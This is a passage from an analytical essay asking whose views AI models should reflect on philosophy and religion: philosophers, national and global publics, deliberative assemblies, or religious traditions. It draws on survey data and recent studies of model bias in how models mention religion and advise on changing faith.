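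The human data have gaps too. The 277 philosophers had answered only 19 of the 100 questions on average. People choose which views to put on a public profile, and they may prefer to display the ones they hold firmly, which would make real philosophers look more divided than they are. The sample was also 74% North American, compared with 50% in the full survey, and included fewer than five specialists in some of the fields that Shi and Haupt discuss. The full survey supports the finding of false stereotypes, so that finding is more certain than the exact size of the gap in variance.

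An older experiment found a closer match, at least in the averages. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken part in a survey by Henne and colleagues on *scientific realism*. This is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Its main rival, instrumentalism, treats theories as tools for making predictions. Respondents rated their agreement with 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 100.

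On average, the model's mean rating for a statement was 8.4 points from the physicists' mean and 8.9 points from the philosophers'. The physicists' result is more informative, because the prompt described only their field, experience and type of research. For philosophers, the prompt stated each one's position in the debate, which should have made their ratings easier to predict. One such position is structural realism, the view that science captures the world's mathematical structure but not what it is made of. Even so, the model's largest error for philosophers, 21 points, was on the statement describing that view.

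The model's ratings were again too narrowly spread. The standard deviation of the real philosophers' ratings was on average about 12 points larger than the model's, and that of the physicists' ratings about 15 points larger. On most statements, people's ratings covered the scale fairly evenly or piled up at one end, while the model's clustered around a middle value. The model was also less inclined towards realism than the people it imitated, and more consistent in taking one side. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera think that a judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart. That may be true if the judge saw only the averages, but a judge who saw all the ratings could look for the missing extremes.

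These imitations could mislead users if a company offered them as a panel of experts. Someone who asked twenty simulated philosophers about immortality would find much more agreement than among real philosophers, and might reasonably take that agreement as evidence. A developer that only wants to tell users how philosophers divide can quote the survey and say who was polled, without simulating anyone.

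## The general public as the reference

Professional philosophers are a small, self-selected group, and the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots never chose them as guides. A developer might therefore prefer a model that answers as the public would. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports that in early December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major AI model of building secular and progressive political views into their models' answers. Whether an answer is unusually secular depends on which public it is compared with, and publics differ a great deal.

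### Which public?

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether a person needs to believe in God to be moral and have good values (Evans, 2026, *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it’s necessary*). In Indonesia 99% said yes, and in Sweden 10% did. The table shows how the answer varies with the population surveyed. Its last row is an estimate that weights each country by its approximate number of adults.

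| Population | Share who say belief in God is necessary |
|---|---|
| Americans | 31% |
| Indians | 85% |
| The median country of the 25 | 31% |
| The average of the 25 countries | 43% |
| All adults in the 25 countries | about 65% |

The public's answer is no if each country counts equally, since a majority said so in 17 of the 25, but yes if each person does, mainly because India has about two-fifths of the adults in these countries. Even the second result may not hold worldwide, because Pew's list leaves out China. If no Chinese adult thought belief necessary, adding China would lower the share saying yes from 65% to about 45%. Adding Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, which are also missing, would probably raise it again.

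A system's users are a third possible public, and the one Altman wanted ChatGPT to reflect for now. Suppose that a third of a chatbot's users live in the United States, a third in India and a third in western European countries where about 20% of people think belief in God is necessary for morality. If the users are typical of their countries, 45% of them think so. Now suppose the company grows in India until half its users live there and a quarter live in each of the other places. The share rises to 55%, so the company's growth in India has changed the majority answer about God and morality. The users probably aren't typical of their countries, though. People who pay for a chatbot in Mumbai are likely to be younger and richer than most Indians.

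The public of one country is easier to defend as the reference, because its members share laws and institutions and can complain to a government they elected. But a company that sells everywhere would then need a different default answer for each country. A user in Jakarta would read that morality requires belief in God, and a user in Stockholm would read that it doesn't. Both answers would accurately report local opinion, but at least one must be wrong about morality unless moral truth varies by country.

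Public opinion in any of these countries can also change faster than a developer replaces its survey data. The share of Germans who think belief in God is necessary for morality fell from 37% to 21% between 2022 and 2025, while the share of Indians who think so rose from 70% in 2013 to 85%. And a developer can't fill gaps in the data by inferring one opinion from another. More Poles than Americans believe in God (83% against 78%), but only 16% of Poles think morality depends on it, about half the American share.

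### Lay answers to philosophers' questions

Pollsters often ask about God but seldom about free will. Most evidence on lay views about topics like free will comes from *experimental philosophy*, in which researchers give short stories to people without philosophical training and ask for their judgement. The participants are usually students or online volunteers, so the percentages represent those groups better than any national population.

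In *Surveying Freedom* (2005), Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked students to imagine a supercomputer that can deduce the future from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Before a man named Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Most students said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will (76%) and that he was to blame (83%). These answers look like compatibilism, which 59.2% of philosophers accept or lean toward.

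On trolley cases, the public seems more willing than philosophers to sacrifice one person for five. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 website visitors in 42 countries, of whom 81% endorsed switching the trolley and 51% endorsed pushing the man. In the PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, 63.4% would switch and 56.0% would not push. Part of the difference may come from the extra options that survey offered, such as saying that the case was underdescribed. Both groups find pushing harder to accept than switching, a pattern Awad and colleagues found across the countries they studied.

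Philosophers and the public disagree more clearly about whether morality is objective. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 62.1% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright reported a study that carefully explained the options to lay participants before asking for their views. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, and many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends both on their own beliefs and on those of their culture. An AI that followed philosophers would tell users that slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it, but if it followed these participants, it might have to add that this is true only relative to the beliefs of a person or culture.

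The public and philosophers may disagree most about machine consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. About two-thirds gave a rating above the minimum. In the 2020 survey, only 3.4% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that current AI systems are conscious. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because someone who gives a rating of 5 out of 100 hardly believes that ChatGPT is conscious, and the philosophers answered two years before ChatGPT existed. Still, a developer who trains a model to flatly deny having experiences is probably not following the American public.

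For many other positions, there are no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The longer questionnaire that Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave to their models has no human norms. One answer the models had in common was that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. Without a survey, nobody can tell whether that opinion is ordinary or very unusual among people.

### When the wording makes the opinion

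These studies might give a developer a rough set of lay views to follow if those views were stable, but people's answers about free will change with how the question is asked. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which everything that happens, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before it. They asked some participants whether a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in the same universe and kills his wife and children to be with his secretary. Of these, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

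So most people give incompatibilist answers when asked in general and compatibilist answers when asked about a murderer. Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion distorts the second judgement. Nahmias argues that the first is distorted, because many readers take the description to mean that people's thoughts and wishes make no difference to what they do, which determinism does not imply. If he is right, the 86% are rejecting a view that no compatibilist holds. The two explanations imply opposite conclusions about what the public believes, and we can't tell which is correct from the percentages alone.

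Many people may have had no view until the experimenter asked. Political scientists have long known that survey respondents will give opinions they don't have. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. The PhilPapers Survey leaves out respondents who are unfamiliar with a question. If a survey of the public on compatibilism did the same, it would have hardly anyone left.

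Even on a familiar subject, people's judgements about a story can suggest a different opinion from the one they state. In *Belief in belief*, Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025) tested 3,804 people in eight fairly secular countries, including China, Czechia, Japan and Sweden. They adapted an experiment by Knobe in which a company's boss adopts a profitable policy after hearing that it will also affect the environment. People tend to say that the boss intentionally harmed the environment if the effect is bad, but not that he intentionally helped it if the effect is good. So when someone judges a side effect to be intentional, this can be an indirect sign that they think it is bad.

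In the new version, the side effect was either that more people became atheists or that more people came to believe in God. Participants, including atheists, were more likely to call the increase in atheism intentional than the increase in belief. Gervais and colleagues conclude that people in these countries intuitively prefer religious belief to atheism, even if they have stopped believing themselves.

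The inference is indirect. Researchers still disagree about why side effects produce this pattern, and people might find it stranger for atheism to increase by accident. If the conclusion is right, a developer who wants a model to follow Swedes has to choose between the opinion they give Pew, that morality doesn't need God, and a reaction that favours belief. The stated opinion seems the better choice, because people can defend it, revise it and object when a model gets it wrong. That rule helps less with free will, because people stated both of the conflicting answers.

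### Asking people after they have studied the question

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed *deliberative polling* to address this difficulty. Organisers survey a random sample of people and send them briefing material setting out the main arguments on each side. The participants then discuss the issues in moderated small groups and put questions to experts, usually over a weekend, before answering the same survey again. The second set of answers is supposed to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to think properly.

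Opinions can change a lot at these events. One in 2019, called America in One Room, brought together 523 registered voters. Before it, 79% of the Republicans agreed that undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live in the United States, and afterwards 40% did.

A change that large makes the result more considered but less representative. The participants were typical of American voters when they arrived, but a model that followed the Republican participants' final views would have contradicted most Republicans who stayed at home. The model's developer could only reply that those Republicans would have agreed if they had attended. This is an argument about what people ought to think on reflection, and a philosopher could make much the same argument for following philosophers.

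Deliberation would still avoid one problem with a survey of experts, which is that philosophers of religion may have chosen their subject because they already believed in God. If 500 randomly chosen people spent some weeks on the arguments for and against God, the difference between their first and last answers would be some evidence of how the arguments affect people who did not seek them out. But the organisers would have to write a fair briefing, which is harder for the existence of God than for an immigration bill, and the experts advising the participants would be the same philosophers whose authority was in doubt. A few weeks may also be too short.

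Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a global citizens' assembly to deliberate on how fast AI should develop. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The pace of AI development suits an assembly better than most philosophical questions do, because someone has to decide it, and people who disagree about the answer can still accept the procedure. A vote on whether free will is compatible with determinism would settle nothing, because nobody has to decide that by a given date.

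### How close models come to any public

Models already resemble some publics more than others. Yan Tao and colleagues put questions from international values surveys to five of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* shows the models among 107 countries and territories on two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. According to QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025), GPT's answers fell among those of English-speaking Protestant societies, which emphasize gay rights, environmental protection and individual autonomy. The answers were far from opinions common in the Philippines or Nigeria.

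This partly supports Vance's complaint. The models do look secular and progressive from Manila or Lagos, but much less so from the United States, which is itself an English-speaking and historically Protestant society. The 2025 global study by Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On 144 questions from the World Values Survey, DeepSeek-R1's answers were about as close to Americans' as the average human answer is, which they count as appropriate alignment. Its answers were further than that baseline from those of most countries, especially developing ones such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Neither study refutes Vance, because a model can match the American average well and still lean to one side on the questions that divide Americans. But the people with the strongest grounds to say that chatbots ignore their views mostly live outside the United States.

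DeepSeek-R1's answers were not especially close to those of the Chinese public either, although it is a Chinese model and handles Chinese well. Haslett and colleagues found the same in ten Chinese models, so a model built in a country does not necessarily answer as that country's citizens do.

A simple remedy would be to choose the public by the user's language. Liu and colleagues tried this with eight languages and ten countries. Asking the questions in a country's own language brought the answers closer to that country's in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They say in their summary that language works better than existing methods, but their results for China and Germany suggest that it works about as well as a persona prompt, and that combining the two works best. The table gives the average score over eight models, where 1 is a perfect match.

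| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| The country's language | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, told to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| The country's language, told the same | 0.859 | 0.877 |

GPT-5 gained much more from the persona than from the language. Its match with China rose from 0.835 to 0.860 when the questions were in Chinese, and to 0.895 when they were in English with a Chinese persona. Its match with Germany fell very slightly when the questions were in German with no persona. Durmus and colleagues had found no improvement from translation, though they tested one older model and read its token probabilities instead of asking it for percentages.

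Language is also a poor guide to nationality. Pew found that 22% of people in Britain and 94% in Kenya think belief in God is necessary for morality, and many Kenyans write to chatbots in English. A user who switches to a language in which little of the press is free may get the state's view along with the public's.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models with the last three waves of the survey, using 75 questions that appeared in all three, and found that the models were closest to the most recent wave. This is only partly reassuring, because the interviews for that wave took place between 2017 and 2022, before the drop in Germany on Pew's question.

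They suggest that the average human distribution might be the ideal target, since no model can match every country at once. But on Pew's question, the average of the 25 countries is 43%, and only Israel, Argentina and South Korea come within five points of it. Most countries are far above or below it, so a model that matched the average would misrepresent nearly all of them. The average may still be the fairest single target.

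### Letting the public write the rules

A company can ask the public how its model should behave instead of having the model copy the public's answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about a thousand Americans, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography, to propose principles for an AI constitution and vote on them. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the resulting document emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's own constitution did. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

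For philosophical questions, the emphasis on impartiality matters most. If the public wants a model to be impartial about abortion or God, a model that repeated the majority's view on either would go against the public's wishes. A developer who says its model follows the public has to say whether it means the public's opinions or the rules the public wants for models, because the two can require opposite replies to the same user.

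*OpenAI x DFT* describes another exercise from that period, funded by OpenAI. The Meaning Alignment Institute recruited 500 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and politics, and gave them hard cases such as a message from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Each participant told a chatbot how ChatGPT should reply, and the chatbot asked follow-up questions until it found a value behind the reply that the participant endorsed. For example, someone who first suggested "talk to the local religious leader" might turn out to care that the girl has wise mentors.

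Participants then read stories, written by a language model, about a person who moved from one of these values to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. They called the result a *moral graph*. Of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two because participants disagreed about the direction. Republicans and Democrats often agreed on a third value that both thought wiser than their own. Participants also thought it wiser to help users think critically about disputed views than to give them a bulleted list.

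The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement over values is an illusion created by slogans. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the figure of two out of 71. A story about personal growth encourages readers to approve of the value it ends with, so the storytelling may have produced some of the agreement. Showing participants each pair of values in both directions, with equally good stories, would separate this effect from agreement with the values themselves. The agreement is also about how to talk to the girl. Participants who agreed that she needs good mentors still disagreed about abortion, and the graph doesn't contain an answer the model could use if she asks whether abortion is wrong.

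OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed a more international group of about a thousand people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different replies, ranking four candidate replies to each prompt and explaining the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

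The 80% figure measures agreement between rankings, not the share of the world's people who approve of the Model Spec, which none of the participants had to read. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as seems likely, a random ranking would agree half the time, and 80% means agreement on about five of the six pairs in each set. The figure would be easier to judge beside the rate at which participants agreed with one another.

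A more serious reason for doubt is that GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the replies, had already been trained on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the 80% may show only that GPT-5 has learned what people like. OpenAI could find out how much by having the same model rank the replies with no Model Spec, or with one that has different rules.

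OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. A researcher read through the responses, and an automated loop had a model suggest new wording and test whether it raised agreement. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the loop had missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the rules on generating political content were among those that changed.

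The public's role was advisory, and OpenAI decided which parts of public opinion to follow. OpenAI says that proposals about rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed, and it did not go back to the participants with the final wording. Some of this caution is reasonable. A person who ranks four replies to one prompt isn't thinking about what happens when a million people send similar prompts, and OpenAI's reviewers worried that permissive rules could allow mass political manipulation.

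*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* judges that such efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although the major companies have clearly explored them. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* objects that Anthropic's constitution does not draw on public discourse, even though the company's own research had shown that democratic input works. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood points out that particular groups write constitutions, so a model trained on one may take on their culture while its makers consider the principles universal.

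In 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as its way of helping to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In a follow-up study that reused the 2025 prompts, it asked participants to rate six possible features of a reply from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). Unlike a ranking, a rating records how much a person cares. Participants could also write in other features, but nobody else saw or rated these, so the study could not show whether anyone else agreed with them.

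Two proposals from November 2026 would change who asks the public, or who answers on its behalf. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public help draft a constitution for sovereign models, which governments build for their own countries. The drafters would then repeatedly test, criticise and revise it. The paper argues that a commercial model designed for use everywhere isn't fully accountable to any public, while a national project has a definite public and a democratic mandate. This settles which public counts, at least for a democracy. But it does little for citizens in the minority, and a government that controls the press could use the same procedure to present its own views as the public's.

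*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) proposes using AI agents to extend public input beyond the few hundred or thousand people whom organisers can afford to recruit. Cost is a real obstacle, but agents that stand in for people would need to disagree as much as people do. Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers disagreed less than real ones, even though the models had been given each philosopher's training and speciality. An agent given only a citizen's age, country and religion has less to go on. A developer who polled a million such agents about free will might measure the model's default answer instead of public opinion.

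## Religious and cultural traditions as the reference

A survey of Catholics measures what Catholics think, which can differ a great deal from what the Catholic Church teaches. In a 2024 Pew survey, 83% of American Catholics said that the Church should allow contraception. Pope Paul VI had rejected it in his 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, against the advice of most of his commission on birth control. A model that followed the members, or most of the commission, would tell a Catholic user that contraception is acceptable, while one that followed Church teaching would say that it is wrong.

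A tradition's answer to a question may come from texts, recognised authorities, agreement among scholars or long practice, and the number of followers who hold a view may not count. A developer who wants a model to follow a tradition therefore has to know how that tradition settles questions, including which source prevails when two conflict.

### May a person lie to protect a friend?

Suppose an armed man asks where your friend is hiding. Catholic teaching, Sunni Islamic law and Confucianism all value honesty, but they treat this case differently.

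In the Catholic Church, the pope and bishops interpret scripture and earlier teaching, and they publish a summary, the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*. According to the Catechism, lying is wrong by its nature, though how serious a lie is depends on the circumstances and the harm it does. Nobody has to reveal the truth to someone with no right to know it, so you may stay silent or give a guarded reply. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas likewise wrote that you may prudently conceal the truth but may not lie, even to save someone from danger.

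The first edition of the Catechism defined lying more narrowly, as leading into error someone "who has the right to know the truth", and the armed man arguably has no such right. The official Latin edition of 1997 dropped those words. Some Catholic theologians still defend the narrower definition, and most Catholics would probably lie to the man, but neither fact changes the official text. A model trained on web pages has probably learned both versions.

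Sunni Islam has no equivalent of the pope. Jurists derive rulings from the Quran, reports of what Muhammad said and did (hadith), the consensus of scholars, and analogy. Four schools of law have coexisted for centuries. A central text on lying is a hadith in *Sahih Muslim*, one of the most respected collections. This hadith allows untruth in war, between husband and wife, and to make peace between people. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century jurist, stated a more general rule in *Riyad al-Salihin*. He forbade lying where honest words would achieve a good aim. Where only a lie would achieve it, he held that lying is permissible if the aim is permissible and obligatory if the aim is obligatory. His example was someone hiding from an oppressor who wants to kill him, and he concluded that a person who knows the hiding place must lie.

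Al-Nawawi thought it safer still to choose words that are true in a second sense. His commentary on *Sahih Muslim* records that some scholars, including al-Tabari, read the hadith as allowing only such ambiguous words. So a model could report both a leading Sunni answer, that you must protect your friend even by lying, and a respected dissent. Each view's weight depends on the scholars who held it and their arguments, not on how many Muslims agree.

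Confucianism has no office that issues rulings, and few people would call themselves members. Its authority lies in classical texts and centuries of commentary, which often discuss cases instead of stating rules. The closest case is in the *Analects*, where a governor praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that there is uprightness in doing so. The word for "cover up" could mean staying silent, so the passage may not permit an outright lie.

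Zhu Xi praised this kind of concealment as the height of principle and human feeling, and candidates for the Chinese civil service studied his commentary for about six centuries. Chinese philosophers still argue about the passage, which Liu Qingping has criticised for putting family above justice and so encouraging corruption, and which Guo Qiyong has defended. A Confucian answer about the armed man would depend on your relationship to the person in hiding. Mencius, the most influential of Confucius's early followers, says that trust is the virtue proper to friends, which is a reason both to protect your friend and not to deceive them.

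It is hard to see how Altman's "weighted average" would combine these three answers. The Catholic answer forbids lying, the leading Sunni answer requires it if nothing else will work, and the Confucian answer depends on what you owe the particular person.

### How often models mention religion

Most people who ask a chatbot about honesty or grief don't name a tradition, so whether one comes up depends on the chatbot's default answer. Researchers in the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI tested this in May 2026. The consortium brings together four American religious universities: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish).

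Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) describe the consortium's AllFaith benchmark in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They asked 27 models the same 150 questions, once each, with no instructions about how to behave. The questions concern matters such as marriage, addiction, forgiveness and the meaning of life, but don't ask about religion directly. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave full credit to any answer that mentioned a religion, a religious practice such as prayer or meditation, or a religious leader. The average score was 0.084, so the models mentioned religion in about 13 of their 150 answers on average.

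The researchers surveyed 1,125 American adults. For each of ten questions, participants rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The table shows the gaps by theme. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the figures for three of the themes. Deseret News (2026) gives those for existential questions, but describes the human figure as covering "religion or ethics".

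| Theme | People who thought religion relevant | Model answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential and metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The researchers' method of choosing questions makes these gaps larger. They started with 837,989 conversations from WildChat and had a language model keep only questions for which religion should be part of a strong answer. Further filtering left 205. The researchers added 138 questions from religious and Jewish community sources, 60 of them from Latter-day Saint materials. They had people rate all 343 questions, compared the ratings with the models' answers, and kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch.

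This last step means that the benchmark can't show how often models leave religion out in general. In principle, the models could have mentioned religion in their answers to the other 193 questions, 56% of the pool, and still scored zero on the 150 that remained. The figures in the table therefore exaggerate the omission, but Wingate and colleagues report that models generally didn't refer to religion across the full pool either. They also report a correlation of only 0.26 between people's ratings and the models' behaviour.

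The selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. According to its summary, models mention religion more readily on abstract questions about death and meaning than in practical situations such as grief, but in the table, grief has the highest rate of mentions and existential questions the lowest. If models often mentioned religion when asked what happens after death, those questions would have had small mismatches and tended to drop out, leaving the existential questions on which models did not mention religion. The paper also ranks grief near the top in one place and near the bottom in another, so the claim about abstract and practical questions needs testing on questions not selected for mismatch.

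The human figures also need careful reading, because the survey asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", not a chatbot's answer. Someone who expects a neighbour to mention God may not want software to do it. The average rating across the pool was about 3, which meant "maybe", so the percentages probably count many people who only thought that religion might come up. When BYU announced the results, it said that most people "expect religious perspectives" in responses to ethics questions. That is stronger than "maybe" and doesn't fit the 45% for ethics in the table.

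One of the paper's examples shows that people can expect an answer to mention religion even when it doesn't need to. For "How old is the universe?", the human score was 0.65 and the models' score was zero. GPT-5.4 had answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which leaves out creation stories but correctly answers a user who asked for a number.

The scoring can be both generous and strict. Slides by CEFE-AI (2026) show an answer about happiness that earned the top score for including "a reference to Buddhism", although it mentioned Buddhism briefly, alongside Stoicism. A Baptist or Muslim user would have found little of their tradition in it. But the paper presents another GPT-5.4 reply, to someone who regretted a year of mistakes, as containing no religion, although the reply suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor". That suggestion arguably deserved credit under the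 researchers' rule.

Nobody outside the companies knows why models leave religion out. David Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution, and they suspect that the omission is unplanned. Grok 4.20 scored well above most models. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, Wingate, who leads the project, guessed that the difference arises in alignment tuning, since the companies train on much of the same text. He considered whether other companies had suppressed religion but said he had no evidence that they had. He also said that models might treat religion as theology, and so as little use to someone asking what to do.

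### Silence and unasked religion

The term *omissive bias*, which comes from this paper, implies that silence can be a fault. Wingate and colleagues draw on George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who argued in 1976 that a group missing from the media comes to seem as if it doesn't exist. Wingate's team fears that if chatbots never bring up religion, they will gradually erase it from the conversations that shape society. The team also accepts that companies may reasonably worry that a user who asked about grief and got a sermon could feel the chatbot was proselytising.

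Wingate's interviewer, DZ Kalman, thinks Silicon Valley avoids this by having models leave out all religions, as though they cancelled each other out, until a user says that they are Jewish or Catholic. Wingate replied that secular rationalism is itself a principled position, not a neutral one. He would like a model to mention in a sentence that there are also religious perspectives on the question, and to offer to explore them.

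The fear of erasure is a prediction that these studies don't test. Wingate's other argument is stronger. He worries that chatbots isolate people, and he wants chatbots to direct grieving users to other people. According to him, models already suggest friends, family and therapists but almost never clergy. A model that lists people to talk to could add "someone from your religious community, if you have one". This wouldn't endorse any belief or favour one faith, and it would remind some users of help they already have. Adding Genesis to an answer about the age of the universe would help the person asking much less.

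Even a gentle suggestion to see a pastor can be unwelcome, and a chatbot should not make one to someone who has said they left a church after abuse. Some of the consortium's ideas also go well beyond mentioning religion. Its slides list ways AI could treat the subject, including "Amplify the good in religion" and acknowledging that religion is important to flourishing. A company that adopted these would be taking sides against users who think religion does more harm than good. Amplifying the good in religion is also hard to reconcile with the line from OpenAI's Model Spec that opens the same slides, which says an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

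### Advice on changing religion

The consortium's second study tested whether models treat religions alike once a user has named them. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user had always belonged to one religion and now felt drawn to another, and asked each model for its thoughts. The prompts covered every ordered pair of 14 options, including atheism and agnosticism, which made 182 prompts per model and 3,640 replies in all.

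GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1, for strongly discouraging the change, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. On a sample of 28 replies, its scores were within a point of six human raters' consensus 88% of the time. For each religion $r$, the researchers averaged the scores for joining it ($J_r$) and for leaving it ($L_r$), and took the difference:

$$\Delta_r=J_r-L_r$$

A positive difference means models encouraged joining the religion more than leaving it. Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism had the highest average differences, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism had the lowest. The odds that models would encourage leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that models would encourage joining were 67% lower.

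These differences are only relative. Every reply counts once as leaving one religion and once as joining another, so the 14 differences must add up to zero. A model could rate every change 4 (neutral) except those involving Jehovah's Witnesses, where it gives 2 for joining and 6 for leaving. Jehovah's Witnesses would then have a difference of −4, and each of the other 13 religions would have +0.31, although the model rates those 13 alike. Some of the apparent favour towards other religions may therefore come from the models' bias against one or two.

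The models also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Buddhism was close to even because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models disfavoured it. For nine of the 14 options, the models did not reach the 75% agreement the researchers required for consensus. Claude models tended to discourage any change and all the others tended to encourage it, with Grok 4.20 the most uneven. Atheism's low rank can also mislead, because the models did support becoming an atheist, though less than they supported ceasing to be one.

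Whether these differences are unfair depends on the reasons for them. Israelsen and colleagues don't assess whether they amount to bias, because religions differ in how much they demand and in whether they welcome converts. But in his interview, Wingate called the unevenness a form of bias and said there should be none. He accepts a model that is cautious about every change or supportive of every change, but not one that is cautious about some and supportive of others.

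Equal treatment can't mean identical replies, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user who was considering the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. If that is true, a prospective member would want to know it. The warning becomes unfair if the model leaves out similar costs when a user is considering another demanding religion. The study scored how encouraging the replies were but not whether they were accurate, so it can't distinguish a fair warning from prejudice. Researchers could tell them apart by listing features such as shunning or pressure to donate and checking whether models mention them for every group that has them.

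Israelsen and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning is largely responsible, because the choice of model and its treatment of particular religions accounted for 36% of the variation in scores. The models also differ in their training text, so this evidence is only suggestive. Early models were openly hostile to some faiths. In 2021, Abubakar Abid and colleagues found that 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims involved violence, against 5% to 15% for other religions. Companies worked to correct hostility to Muslims and Jews, but Wingate guesses that nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses, whom many websites criticise. If he is right, the models' treatment of a religion depends partly on whether anyone complained about how earlier models treated it.

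### What companies have asked religious groups

AI companies have begun to meet religious leaders, partly to discuss how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company has held talks with people from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and academics. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development* reports that a summit with Christian leaders in March was meant to be the first in a series. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI met Sikh, Hindu, Jewish and Latter-day Saint representatives.

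Anthropic says that it isn't aligning Claude with any one tradition's worldview and that it wants the model to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth. It hopes to learn how good character forms. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool to call during a task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments, and found markedly less misaligned behaviour in several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool.

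This makes the traditions advisers rather than a reference population. A rabbi's remark about mentors may improve Claude's conduct without moving its answer on the soul towards Judaism. The meetings do touch on such questions, however. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended one, told the Associated Press that the discussion ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use chatbots. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that Sullivan found Anthropic's engagement more rigorous than other companies'. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican.

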